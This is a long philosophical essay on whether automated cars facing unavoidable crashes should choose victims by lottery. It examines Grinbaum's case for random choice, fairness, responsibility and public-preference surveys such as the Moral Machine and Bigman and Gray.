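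But bad luck on the road is not evenly spread. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues that an artificial lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one that we suspect of bias. He was writing about the English city of Brighton and Hove, where there was an outcry when school places began to be allocated by lot. Streets can be biased too. People who walk slowly spend longer on each crossing, so a rule that cars always stay on course would put more of the danger on old and disabled people. A draw would move half of that danger to the people at the side, but it would not remove the bias entirely, because people who spend more time near traffic take part in more draws.

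A designed lottery is also easier to check. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, point out that people are bad at choosing randomly in their heads and sometimes cheat when they toss a coin. A machine can draw at once, and outsiders can verify the draw from its code. They will also want to know where the random number came from, because a manufacturer that picks the seed for a pseudo-random generator could in principle work out the results beforehand. A physical source such as electronic noise removes that suspicion, provided the car records the number for investigators to examine.

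Staying on course in the one-against-one case is therefore a respectable second best, only modestly worse than a lottery. It is impartial, and roughly fair to the extent that nobody can predict who will be in front.

### When claims are not equal

Equal chances are fair only between people with equal claims. In Kauppinen's example of the three racing students, a coin toss would unfairly give Sven, the man on the footpath, a half chance of dying because they were racing. Drawing lots would also be unfair between a passenger who knowingly rode in an experimental car and a pedestrian who had accepted no such risk.

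These examples limit the use of lotteries but don't refute the argument for them. Broome's theory already requires people's chances to be proportional to the strength of their claims. If a slightly careless pedestrian had a claim half as strong as an innocent one's, the car could give the careless pedestrian a one-third chance of survival and the innocent one a two-thirds chance. This would suit cases of partial responsibility, such as Kauppinen's example of a driver who has looked after the car and drives carefully, but loses control through a freak accident. The driver isn't to blame, but chose to do something risky and so should bear somewhat more of the danger than a bystander.

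James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood have objected to lotteries of this kind, asking how anyone could quantify the strength of a claim. Nathaniel Sharadin replies that their objection does not undermine Broome's account of fairness. Even if Sharadin is right, a car needs a number for the strength of each claim, and it can't easily determine who is responsible. Without reliable evidence about responsibility, the safest assumption is that the claims are equal.

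### Swerving at random

The one-against-one case assumes that both manoeuvres are equally certain to kill one person, which is rarely true in practice. Lin notes that a violent swerve, even around a squirrel, can make a car lose control. Suppose that swerving kills the person at the side and, one time in ten, a third person too. The expected number of deaths is then 1.1 for swerving, 1 for staying on course and 1.05 for an equal lottery between the two. The lottery also exposes the third person to a 5% risk of death, which they would not face if the car stayed on course.

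Predictability also matters, because people who see a car with failed brakes coming can tell which way to jump if they know it will stay on course, but not if it might swerve. A car that drew lots only between manoeuvres of nearly equal total risk would avoid most of this extra danger, but it would then stay on course, without drawing lots, in many crashes that look like the one-against-one case.

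## Random choice as a way to keep machines out of moral judgment

Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, recommends random choice because he thinks that a machine which selects its victims by a moral criterion has become a judge of human beings, and that drawing lots is the way to prevent this. The usual arguments for a lottery instead concern the pedestrians, who may have equal claims to survive.

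In the Paris lecture *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* ("Delivering the computer from evil"), Grinbaum (2017) calls chance the only ethically acceptable answer to trolley cases. He developed the idea in a book, *Les robots et le mal* (2019), and defended it in Orange's *Randomness*, a conversation with Frédéric Serval.

### Grinbaum's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. When every option harms someone, no criterion for choosing between them is ethically flawless. A calculation by fixed rules, for instance, will never fully satisfy us, because our judgment also depends on later consequences that are still uncertain.
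2. A calculation also needs conflicting values on one numerical scale. Grinbaum says a moral dilemma runs much deeper than a comparison such as 7 > 4. He does not know whether justice matters more than freedom, and decides by context and instinct. Programmers cannot encode a ranking that people themselves refuse to make.
3. A learning machine knows the words "good" and "evil" from human texts, but does not know good and evil. These should remain purely human concepts.
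4. Drawing lots is the only procedure that is neither good nor bad. A machine that faces such a conflict should therefore draw lots, and by doing so it avoids becoming a moral agent.

In the Orange conversation, Grinbaum describes a lottery as "removing the machine from the field of ethical judgement". He does not claim that it reduces harm.

Flaws in every criterion for choosing whom to harm are not enough to justify a lottery, because some criteria may be worse than others and a lottery has flaws of its own. If a car must hit either two people or one, a lottery with equal odds kills the two half the time. Drawing lots is also not always neutral. If a car with working brakes drew lots between stopping and driving into a pedestrian, people would condemn the procedure. A lottery is acceptable only after somebody has judged that the car has no better option, and that is a moral judgment.

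The objection to numbers also applies beyond crashes. If nobody may measure a cyclist's safety and a passenger's time on the same scale, a car that comes up behind a cyclist should apparently choose at random between passing closely and waiting. Grinbaum could reply, as he says in the conversation, that the problem is most serious when lives are at stake, but overtaking a cyclist also carries a small risk of death, and a fleet of cars overtakes cyclists thousands of times a day.

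### Joshua and Achan

Grinbaum supports his argument with a story from the Book of Joshua. After capturing Jericho, the Israelites lose a battle at a town called Ai. God tells Joshua that someone has taken forbidden plunder and must die for it. In the Talmud's retelling, Joshua asks who it was. God replies, "Am I an informer?" and tells him to cast lots.

The lot falls on a man called Achan, who protests that it could have fallen on Joshua. Joshua begs him to confess, because the tribes will soon divide the promised land by lot. Achan confesses. On Grinbaum's reading, he has understood that trust in the procedure is at stake, not his own life.

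Grinbaum takes God's refusal to name Achan as a model for the machine, which should likewise stay out of human accusations. If a car selects which pedestrian to kill by a random draw, its maker has to defend only the draw, rather than the claim that some fact about the victim counted against her.

The story has a serious weakness as a parallel to a crash, though, because Achan is guilty and the one-against-one case has no culprit. In the Bible, Joshua's messengers find the stolen goods hidden in Achan's tent. A purely random draw among the twelve tribes would have picked the right one only one time in twelve, so the Israelites must have believed that God guided the lot to the culprit.

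In Grinbaum's French lecture, people who cast lots seek the truth "or rather create" it, but in the English text of the conversation they seek the truth rather than create it. The car's random choice resembles a lot only if the lot creates its result. The division of the land is a better parallel, since no tribe had done anything wrong and all of them needed a result they could accept.

In the lecture, Grinbaum also applies the idea beyond cars. He compares learning machines to the informers of ancient Rome. In Philostratus's life of the holy man Apollonius, one prisoner is in jail only because he inherited a fortune, and informers argued that a rich man could finance a plot. A learning machine similarly applies a statistical pattern to an individual who may not fit it. Grinbaum therefore wants some randomness in what machines tell people in conflict with one another.

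Random choice could make matters worse. Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for fraud, 100 of whom are guilty, and its designers replace one result in ten with a coin toss. The coin tosses would flag about 500 people, about 495 of them innocent. A better program would report how weak its evidence is and leave the accusation to a person who can investigate.

### What the designers still decide

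Someone must program a car before it can draw lots. In the survey scenario by Bodenschatz and colleagues, the car makes life-and-death decisions only when it cannot save everyone, chooses between killing one pedestrian and killing two, and may draw between these options with equal odds. A manufacturer would have to set each of these rules.

A car's sensors deliver probabilities, so designers need a threshold for when it should draw lots. They might have it do so only if every manoeuvre carries at least a 5% risk of killing someone. If one manoeuvre carried a 4% risk, the car would then take it without a draw, and whoever set the threshold would have decided that a 4% risk of death does not count as a dilemma.

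The car cannot determine the threshold itself, so people have to write a rule that identifies which choices are moral conflicts. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current AI agents cannot recognise when options are too different in kind to rank. A planner that adds up weighted penalties always produces a lowest total or a tie, so nothing in its output marks a choice as a moral conflict.

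Designers must decide whether the random draw includes driving into a wall and killing a passenger, or a manoeuvre that kills nobody but leaves someone paralysed.

Suppose the planner generates 40 possible paths, of which 30 would kill the pedestrian on the left and 10 would kill the one on the right. If the program picks a path at random, with equal chances for each, the person on the left faces a 75% risk of death. To make the risks equal, designers must have the program group the paths by who dies, and so decide that people rather than paths should have equal chances.

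Serval made the similar point that people always write the formulas, and Grinbaum agreed. Grinbaum could therefore accept everything above and reply that this is just what he wants, because people make the moral choices and the machine makes none. But that would also be true of a car that always brakes and stays in its lane, or one that steers towards fewer people because a public inquiry decided it should. If human authorship is enough to keep the machine out of moral judgment, the lottery is not needed for that purpose.

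The lottery might change how people see the machine. A bereaved family may find it easier to hear that their daughter was chosen at random than that a car classed her as the smaller loss. This is a reasonable psychological claim, but it needs evidence about how people respond to such machines.

CNPEN, a French government committee on digital ethics, tried to prevent the same misunderstanding by changing the vocabulary. Its *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021) criticizes stories in which a car chooses "of its own volition" to run over one person and not another. It recommends that regulations use the term "automated driving vehicle" instead of "autonomous vehicle". It also rejects "delegated driving", which could suggest that the machine has the same moral or even legal status as a human.

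IMT's *Conference Autonomous vehicles* lists Grinbaum in the working group behind this opinion. The committee discussed unavoidable accidents but made no recommendation about them, so it did not adopt his lottery. New terms may not change how people think, but they cause no extra deaths, unlike an equal lottery in the two-against-one case.

### Apparent and verifiable randomness

Serval also objected on technical grounds that a computer's random numbers are usually pseudo-random, so the same code can produce the same sequence on a colleague's machine ten days later. According to Grinbaum, the computer scientist Serge Abiteboul thinks the proposal works only with irreducible randomness, for example from a quantum device. But Grinbaum himself thinks apparent randomness is enough, because the ethical point requires only that users believe the choice is random.

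One of his examples is undefined behaviour. The rules of a programming language leave the results of some operations open, so the programmer may not know what the finished program will do. This would be a poor way to choose at random. A program that reads a memory cell before storing anything there may pick up leftover data, which could be identical in every car of a fleet. All the cars would then swerve every time, while the public believed the choice was random. MISRA C, a coding standard widely used for car software, has rules against undefined behaviour because it makes programs unsafe.

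Serval suggested that apparent randomness makes this a matter of faith, since users would have to believe that the machine really chooses at random. Grinbaum prefers to call it trust and admits that it is hard to win. He says that when people in France hear that university admissions will involve a random draw, they find it unacceptable and even unfair.

Serval's argument is stronger than Grinbaum's. A manufacturer could announce a lottery but secretly program its cars to spare its own subscribers more often. As long as nobody found out, the choice would appear as random as Grinbaum requires. Discovery might take a very long time. If the cars hit the non-subscriber in 60% of the crashes that forced a choice between a subscriber and a non-subscriber, instead of 50%, investigators would need records of about 200 such crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with a standard statistical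 test.

Bodenschatz and colleagues value machine randomisation because people can check it. A person who tossed a coin over a matter of public interest would need something like a notary to prove that the toss was fair. A machine can record its draw in a distributed ledger, a file that many parties hold copies of so that none of them can alter it unnoticed.

Designers can arrange a draw that no single party controls. Suppose the manufacturer and a regulator each choose a digit, 0 or 1, and seal it before seeing the other's. The car swerves if the two digits differ. If either party chooses its digit by tossing a fair coin, the digits differ with probability one half, whatever the other party chose, so the draw is fair as long as one of them is honest. After a crash, investigators open both records and compare the digits. A real system would need a long list of sealed digits, one pair for each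 draw.

This seems to conflict with Grinbaum's praise of opacity. In a talk abstract in MIAI Grenoble Alpes' *Conférence « Les robots et le mal » d'Alexei Grinbaum* (2020), he calls it essential to take AI systems out of human judgment by making them less transparent. He argues in the Orange conversation that people, unlike a fixed formula, are not fully transparent when they make moral choices.

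A draw can be opaque because nobody can predict the result or because nobody can inspect the procedure. Unpredictability is enough for Grinbaum's purpose, since a result that nobody could predict from facts about the victims doesn't reflect a judgment of their worth. A verifiable lottery is unpredictable in this way, and keeping the procedure secret would only make cheating possible. The procedure can be public, as it was when the Israelites cast lots tribe by tribe.

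### Equal, incomparable or on a par

Grinbaum's claim that numbers cannot rank conflicting values covers several situations. Two options may be equally good, in which case the same number can represent both. In other cases, neither option is better, but they are not equal either. Wang calls such options incommensurable and explains the standard test for them. Suppose that neither A nor B is better, and that A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If A and B were equal, A+ would be better than B, so if it isn't, they are not equal.

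The classic example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If two options are equal, a small improvement to one should decide the choice. A slightly more useful post in the army would not have decided the student's choice, so his options were not equal.

In the one-against-one case, by contrast, swerving would lead to a slightly better outcome if the person at the side had a 1% chance of surviving, even if someone still wanted a random draw for the sake of fairness. Grinbaum's argument requires a conflict of values, and there is none here because the two losses are of the same kind.

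The two-against-one case can involve such a conflict, between saving more people and not turning a danger on someone new. A person may be unable to say which course is better and remain just as unsure with three people on the crossing instead of two, in which case the options are not equal for that person.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these can still be comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither seems greater, and a small improvement in one would not change this, so they are not equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad artist, whom she calls Talentlessi. Chang then imagines a series of artists, each slightly better than the one before, leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She thinks such a small difference can never make an artist who is comparable with Mozart incomparable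 with him, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

The same reasoning applies to the car. With a million people on the crossing, nearly everyone would say it is better to swerve. If removing one person never makes comparable options incomparable, we can remove people one at a time until two are left, and the options will still be comparable.

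Critics find this suspiciously like the ancient puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald. Broome holds that it is vague which option is better in such hard cases. Wang mentions a minority view that the choice is hard only because we don't know the answer.

These distinctions affect when a random pick is appropriate:

| Relation | Would a small improvement settle it? | Is a random pick appropriate? |
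|---|---|---|
| Equal | Yes | Yes, it loses nothing |
| Incomparable | Not necessarily | Yes, as no comparison favours either option |
| On a par | Not necessarily | For minor choices; for grave ones, deliberation comes first |

A random draw between incomparable options must first exclude any option that is worse than another. If the draw includes A+, A and B, it may select A even though A+ is better.

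Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and thereby give themselves a reason to choose it. Sartre's student could make himself a soldier or a devoted son, and a coin toss would waste that opportunity. Wang agrees that tossing a coin often seems unfitting in a choice like the student's, but finds it entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday.

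The choice in a crash is as grave as the student's, but the student was mainly committing his own life. An engineer who felt committed to sparing the person at the side would be committing the lives of strangers. A legislature has a better right to do that, and it could commit to either swerving or a lottery. Parity is therefore a reason for a public decision before the crash. Grinbaum's conclusion would follow more easily if the options were incomparable, but he does not show that they are.

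Surveys could help distinguish these attitudes. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes experiments in which people decided which patient should get a kidney, with the option of flipping a coin. It suggests that some may have flipped to avoid making an arbitrary decision. A flip does not show whether someone thought the patients equal or could not rank them. Researchers could find out by slightly improving one patient's prospects and asking again, provided they also asked whether the person had flipped to be fair.

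### When a person should decide

If a machine faces a real conflict of values, the obvious alternative to a lottery is to ask a human. CNPEN recommends that remote operators be able to take control of automated public transport and supervised shared vehicles at any time, as far as this is feasible. It is not feasible in the two-against-one case, because a car at 50 km/h whose brakes fail 40 metres from a crossing will reach it in under three seconds, far too soon for a remote operator to understand the situation.

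A person can still choose the policy in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies. They recorded total deaths, differences between regions and how far the organs travelled. They then identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure and left the choice among these to policymakers. Engineers could do the same for crash policies, including lotteries with different odds.

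Many other decisions leave time for a person to intervene. A hospital with a day to allocate a bed can convene a committee, and a program that flags someone for possible fraud can wait for an investigator. If the committee looks for a reason to prefer one patient and finds that their claims are equal, it can still draw lots. Grinbaum's argument is therefore most plausible for machines that must act in seconds. These machines also require their designers to settle most of the moral questions beforehand.

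### Who answers for the death

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The published summary of Grinbaum's book discusses who was responsible and claims that only chance, built in from the design stage, can free a machine of the responsibility that people want to place on it. But prosecutors did not need chance in the car's design to hold a person responsible. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

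A lottery does not relieve the people involved of responsibility, just as someone who drops bricks from a roof with their eyes shut must answer for a death even though they did not choose the victim. If a car with failed brakes selects at random whom to hit and kills someone, its operator has to explain why the brakes failed, and the manufacturer and regulator have to explain why they chose a lottery. The only thing no one has to explain is why this pedestrian died and not the other one.

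In 1842, an American court tried the sailor Alexander Holmes, who had helped throw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat after a shipwreck. The judge told the jury that people with equal rights to a place should have drawn lots, which he called the fairest method and in some sense an appeal to God. The jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter. In the judge's view, lots could have justified the choice among such people, but the sailors would still have had to show that someone needed to die and that they had drawn from the right group. He thought sailors not needed to work the boat should have gone overboard before any passenger.

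Compensation depends even less on how the car chose. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a vehicle generally has to compensate people the vehicle injures, even if the keeper was not at fault.

A well-designed lottery may even make responsibility clearer. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot foresee what the machines will do and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. The makers of a car that decides by lottery cannot foresee who will die in a particular crash, but they know the odds because they set them, and they can fairly answer for that choice. This is another reason to prefer a verifiable draw to undefined behaviour, where nobody chose the odds and they may be unknown.

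## What people want the machine to do

A carmaker or legislature choosing between a moral rule and a lottery would want to know which the public prefers. Researchers have asked millions of people versions of this question. The answers depend heavily on who might be harmed and on which options the survey offers.

### A good car for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of Americans and appeared in *Science* the following year. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. In the third, people imagined themselves in the car with a relative, and on average they still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the moral scale.

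But few of them wanted to buy such a car. On a scale from 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying one that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19. It was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people to own harm-minimising cars but is tempted to buy one that protects its own passengers. Governments often solve such problems with a rule for everybody, such as requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren, but most people disliked the idea of a legal requirement for cars. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

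A law requiring driverless cars to minimise deaths in crashes could therefore increase deaths overall. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 9,000 of a country's 10,000 road deaths each year, and harm-minimising programs would prevent another 50. If the law delayed the cars by a year, the programs would take 180 years to make up for the 9,000 lives lost. The argument is sound, but the survey answers are weak evidence about sales, since hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car in 2015. Many people now encounter these cars as taxis, whose passengers don't choose the program.

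The conflict also largely disappears when the car is empty, as in the two-against-one case. In their fourth survey, Bonnefon and colleagues gave people 100 points to divide among several programs. Whether people were judging morality, choosing for others or choosing for themselves, they gave many points to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten and few to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save one other.

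Taking the passenger's position changes people's answers less than one might expect. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues asked people to judge a case as the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Those judging as the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those judging as the pedestrian, but most still favoured sacrificing the passenger. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) also found a surprisingly high willingness to sacrifice oneself in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*. Their subjects were willing to swerve onto a pavement if this saved more lives, which a car bound by the traffic code could not do.

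### Forty million forced choices

The largest study is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT and other universities opened in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 pairs of pictures of a car whose brakes had failed. In each pair, one picture showed the car staying on course and the other showed it swerving, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred.

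The scenarios varied nine features at once, such as the number of people in each group, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the influence of each feature while the others varied at random. They report it as the difference between two probabilities of being spared, one for characters with the feature and one for characters with its opposite. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the results:

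| Preference | Difference in the probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

If a choice pits the young against the old, a difference of 0.49 means the young survive about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. By the same calculation, people preferred staying on course only about 53% of the time, so they cared far more about who would die than about whether the car had to turn.

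Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how their residents answered. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is mainly Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also cared less about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women.

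Some of the differences followed social conditions. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters, and people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. Differences between individuals were small by comparison. Among the 492,921 people who answered an optional survey about themselves, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular people all leaned the same way on every feature.

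The sample's size does not make it representative. Visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues say they resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to use driverless cars first. If such people's answers differ from everyone else's by ten percentage points, collecting another 40 million answers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove that difference. The scenarios also specified each character's age and fate with complete certainty.

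The larger problem is that visitors had to pick a victim. Someone who thought a car should ignore age could choose on other grounds, such as always keeping the car on course, but could not state that view during the 13 decisions.

### An option to treat people alike

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how people respond when they can say that a self-driving car should treat both sides equally. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, and the other could also choose equal treatment.

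The option to treat both groups equally changed the results. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Even the number of lives seemed to matter less. When forced to choose, 99.6% saved the larger group, but with the extra option only 60.0% did, and 39.7% chose equal treatment.

In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team objected that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. The team pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy and attract far fewer people. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second survey of 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%,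 but support for treating different numbers of people equally fell to 17.9%.

In unpublished data from the Moral Machine team, 585,531 visitors used sliders after their 13 decisions to show how much each feature should count, with the middle position giving it no weight. The preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. Social status was the exception, since visitors had favoured high-status characters in their decisions but most often set that slider to the middle.

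This evidence is not fully independent of visitors' earlier decisions, because the website used each visitor's decisions to calculate where the sliders started. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* suggests that people may not have wanted to contradict themselves. Still, the result for status shows that a person's choices between victims can differ from the policy they would endorse.

According to Paulo and colleagues, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in 2021 that a car programmed to kill members of one social group outrages people, even when it isn't a group they favour. A car that kills at random outrages them less. This suggests that people object to the selection of victims as well as to the deaths.

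None of this shows that people want a lottery, because a car that always stayed on course could also count as treating everyone equally. To find out whether they do, researchers have to offer a lottery as an option.

### A lottery with money at stake

Bodenschatz and colleagues ran three studies with 935 participants. In the first, 252 students at a German laboratory earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. In the main version, a computer sorted 200 of them into groups of four and randomly picked one member of each group as the decider. The decider could cancel the earnings of one member, cancel the earnings of the other two, or have the computer choose between these outcomes with equal odds.

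The structure matches the two-against-one case, with lost wages instead of deaths. The other 52 students made the same choice hypothetically, knowing that everyone would be paid.

| Situation | People deciding | Harm one | Draw lots | Harm two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, hypothetical | 52 | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Earnings, real | 50 | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Driverless car, hypothetical | 389 | 67.6% | 30.6% | 1.8% |

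With real money at stake, almost as many people drew lots as harmed the one. Those who drew lots accepted an average loss of 1.5 people's earnings when they could have limited it to one. But the evidence that real stakes make lotteries more attractive is weak. The difference between 34.6% and 46% is only a few students, and samples this small would differ by that much about one time in four even if the stakes had no effect.

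The experiment ruled out the possibility that people chose the lottery to avoid knowing whom they had hurt, because the instructions said that the decider would learn the result. A taste for risk is also an unlikely explanation, since older participants chose the lottery more often and older people tend to be more cautious.

To test whether the choice was a moral one, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. On average, the one who drew lots received 45.1 points and the one who harmed a single person received 43.6. The researchers conclude that people chose the lottery for moral reasons, not to avoid deciding. That goes too far, because the raters had not made the choices themselves. A person can also avoid a hard decision and sincerely believe that doing so is right.

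The third study used an American online panel. In its driving case, an empty car must hit either one pedestrian or two, all of them uninvolved and standing on pavements to either side. The car cannot stay on course, so participants could not choose the lottery as a substitute for leaving the car alone. Just under a third of them still chose the lottery.

A separate group of 372 people considered a hospital case in which software must send the only available specialist to one of two Covid-19 patients. One is 50 years old with a 75% chance of survival, and the other is 59 with an 85% chance. Of this group, 51.1% preferred to draw lots, 32.0% would let the younger patient die and 16.9% would let the older one die.

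Bodenschatz and colleagues expected this increase because the hospital case has no clear best option. That is plausible, but the cases also differ in other ways. In the hospital, one patient dies whatever the software chooses, so a lottery adds no expected deaths, and the software fails to save a patient rather than killing one.

The researchers used an American sample partly to see whether lotteries would remain popular in a country with a utilitarian tradition. We can't learn much about national cultures by comparing German students losing wages with American adults imagining deaths. The researchers also excluded the answers of about 30% of the Americans, who had failed attention checks.

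None of the deciders stood to lose from the draw, either. The best evidence about people who do is anecdotal. Bodenschatz and colleagues mention that hospitals in Pennsylvania allocated the scarce Covid-19 drug remdesivir by lottery, and that patients who missed out still supported the method.

### Impartiality without a lottery

People who choose a lottery may want equal chances for the victims, or may only want the car to ignore who the victims are. Paulo and colleagues designed a survey to distinguish these motives. A car with faulty brakes had to kill either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Respondents could choose one of the two victims or a third answer that ignored personal characteristics. Depending on the version, the third answer was that the car would take no action, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim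 from one accident to the next.

All 102 participants answered all nine combinations. They chose the impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant inaction, 67% when it meant random choice and 61% when it meant alternation.

The results suggest that most people want the car to ignore personal characteristics and that they also care how it then decides. Support rose when the impartial answer became inaction, which suggests that people did not mainly want a random draw. They also seem to care about more than impartiality, because the three versions differed in popularity even though none of them takes account of who the victims are. Some of the enthusiasm for random choice in earlier surveys may have been enthusiasm for impartiality, since a draw was the only impartial option available.

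That explanation does not cover the driving case in the American survey by Bodenschatz and colleagues, where the pedestrians had no known characteristics to ignore. Even so, 30.6% of people preferred a lottery to saving two of the three. The newer survey tested only choices between one person and another, so it does not show whether people would prefer inaction when it leads to one more death.

Support for impartiality also depended on the characteristic. People chose the impartial answer 90% of the time for gender and 74% for social status, but only 41% for age. The figures for age show how much the wording matters:

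| Survey | Save the young | Treat both alike |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, forced choice | 96.1% | Not offered |
| Bigman and Gray, "treat equally" | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, without considering personal features | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues, with a specific rule | 58.8% | 41.2% |

Support for treating young and old alike falls as the description becomes more concrete. People may like equality in general but become less enthusiastic when they picture a car killing a child because of it. The surveys used different samples, though, and the last had only 102 people, so part of the difference may have other causes.

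An informal poll suggests another reason for the popularity of inaction. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) asked readers of a robotics website about the helmet case with the two motorcyclists. Only 2% would have the car hit the rider with the helmet. The largest group, 45%, wanted the car to brake and leave it to chance which rider it hit, while 3% wanted a random number generator to decide. Readers apparently accepted chance more readily when it wasn't programmed into the car.

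When the same readers were asked how cars should respond to unavoidable crashes in general, 52% favoured minimising overall harm by spreading it out. This conflicts with their earlier answer, because a car that minimised harm would often hit the rider with the helmet, which almost nobody wanted. The percentages are only a rough guide, since the readers were volunteers and Robohub does not say how many voted.

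### What a coin toss can mean

Even a clear vote for a coin toss is hard to interpret. Economists often assume that someone who is content to toss a coin considers the options equally good. Duncan McElfresh and colleagues tested this assumption in the kidney experiments for *Indecision Modeling*. They showed people 15 pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants, and asked which patient in each pair should receive the only kidney. Sixty people had to pick a patient, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin.

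The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers. If the people who chose it had thought the patients equally deserving, they would presumably have split evenly when forced to choose, and the more popular patient in each pair would have received about 77% of the group's votes. Among those who did have to choose, the figure was 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten coin choices came from people who preferred the more popular patient.

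In a larger experiment, the researchers compared several explanations of when a person tosses a coin to choose between patients. Among people who ever used the coin, 27% were best explained by the patients seeming almost equally deserving, and 21% by both seeming very deserving. For most of the others, a different formula or a neural network that offered no explanation did best, so no single motive accounts for everyone.

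McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people sometimes toss a coin largely to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps responsibility for it. In one example, two patients need a kidney, and one has three alcoholic drinks a week while the other has four. People who had to choose between them overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred to toss a coin when that was an option. Avoidance would explain this, but fairness would explain it equally well, because a difference of one drink a week is a poor reason to deny someone a kidney.

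The difference matters for how cars are programmed. If people want a lottery because they think everyone deserves a chance, that is a reason to program cars to use one. If they only want to be spared the decision, a rule made in advance by a legislature would serve them just as well.

### Should public preferences decide?

The British bioethicist John Harris attacked the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He argued that a majority's approval cannot make it right to kill somebody, and objected that the project goes from finding out what people prefer to treating their agreement as moral permission for engineers to program cars to spare some people and condemn others.

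Awad and colleagues write that policymakers should not treat the study's data as the final word, and need not favour children merely because the public does. But they also look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which is close to the view that Harris attacks.

Bigman and Gray offer a simple test of that view. If the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would take this as evidence that the public wanted racist cars. The same doubt applies to the preference for executives over homeless people, which visitors largely rejected when they could adjust the slider.

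Defenders of surveys usually appeal to consequences. *The Moral Psychology of AI* argues that it would be a "grave mistake" to disregard the views of ordinary people, even though they are often untrained and uninformed. If people dislike a car's principles, they will refuse to use it, and the lives it could have saved will be lost. This is a good reason to find out what people think, but a much weaker reason to do what they want, since a government can also try to persuade them. The argument also gives more influence to potential passengers, who can refuse to ride, than to pedestrians, who cannot opt out of other people's cars.

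*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of experiments that put people into simulated emergencies, cites a stronger proposal, that engineers should base a machine's ethical decisions on the ones people make in the same situation. Simulations can make an emergency more vivid than a picture on a website. But someone with a second to react may show only a reflex, while programmers have months to work out a better response.

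Using people's preferences also requires a way to combine them. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country in the Moral Machine data as a voter with 24 numerical weights, one for each feature of the characters and situations. Suppose one country gives each life a weight of 2 and adds 3 for a child. It would save one child over two adults, because the child scores 5 and the adults score 4 together. A country that added only 1 for a child would save the adults.

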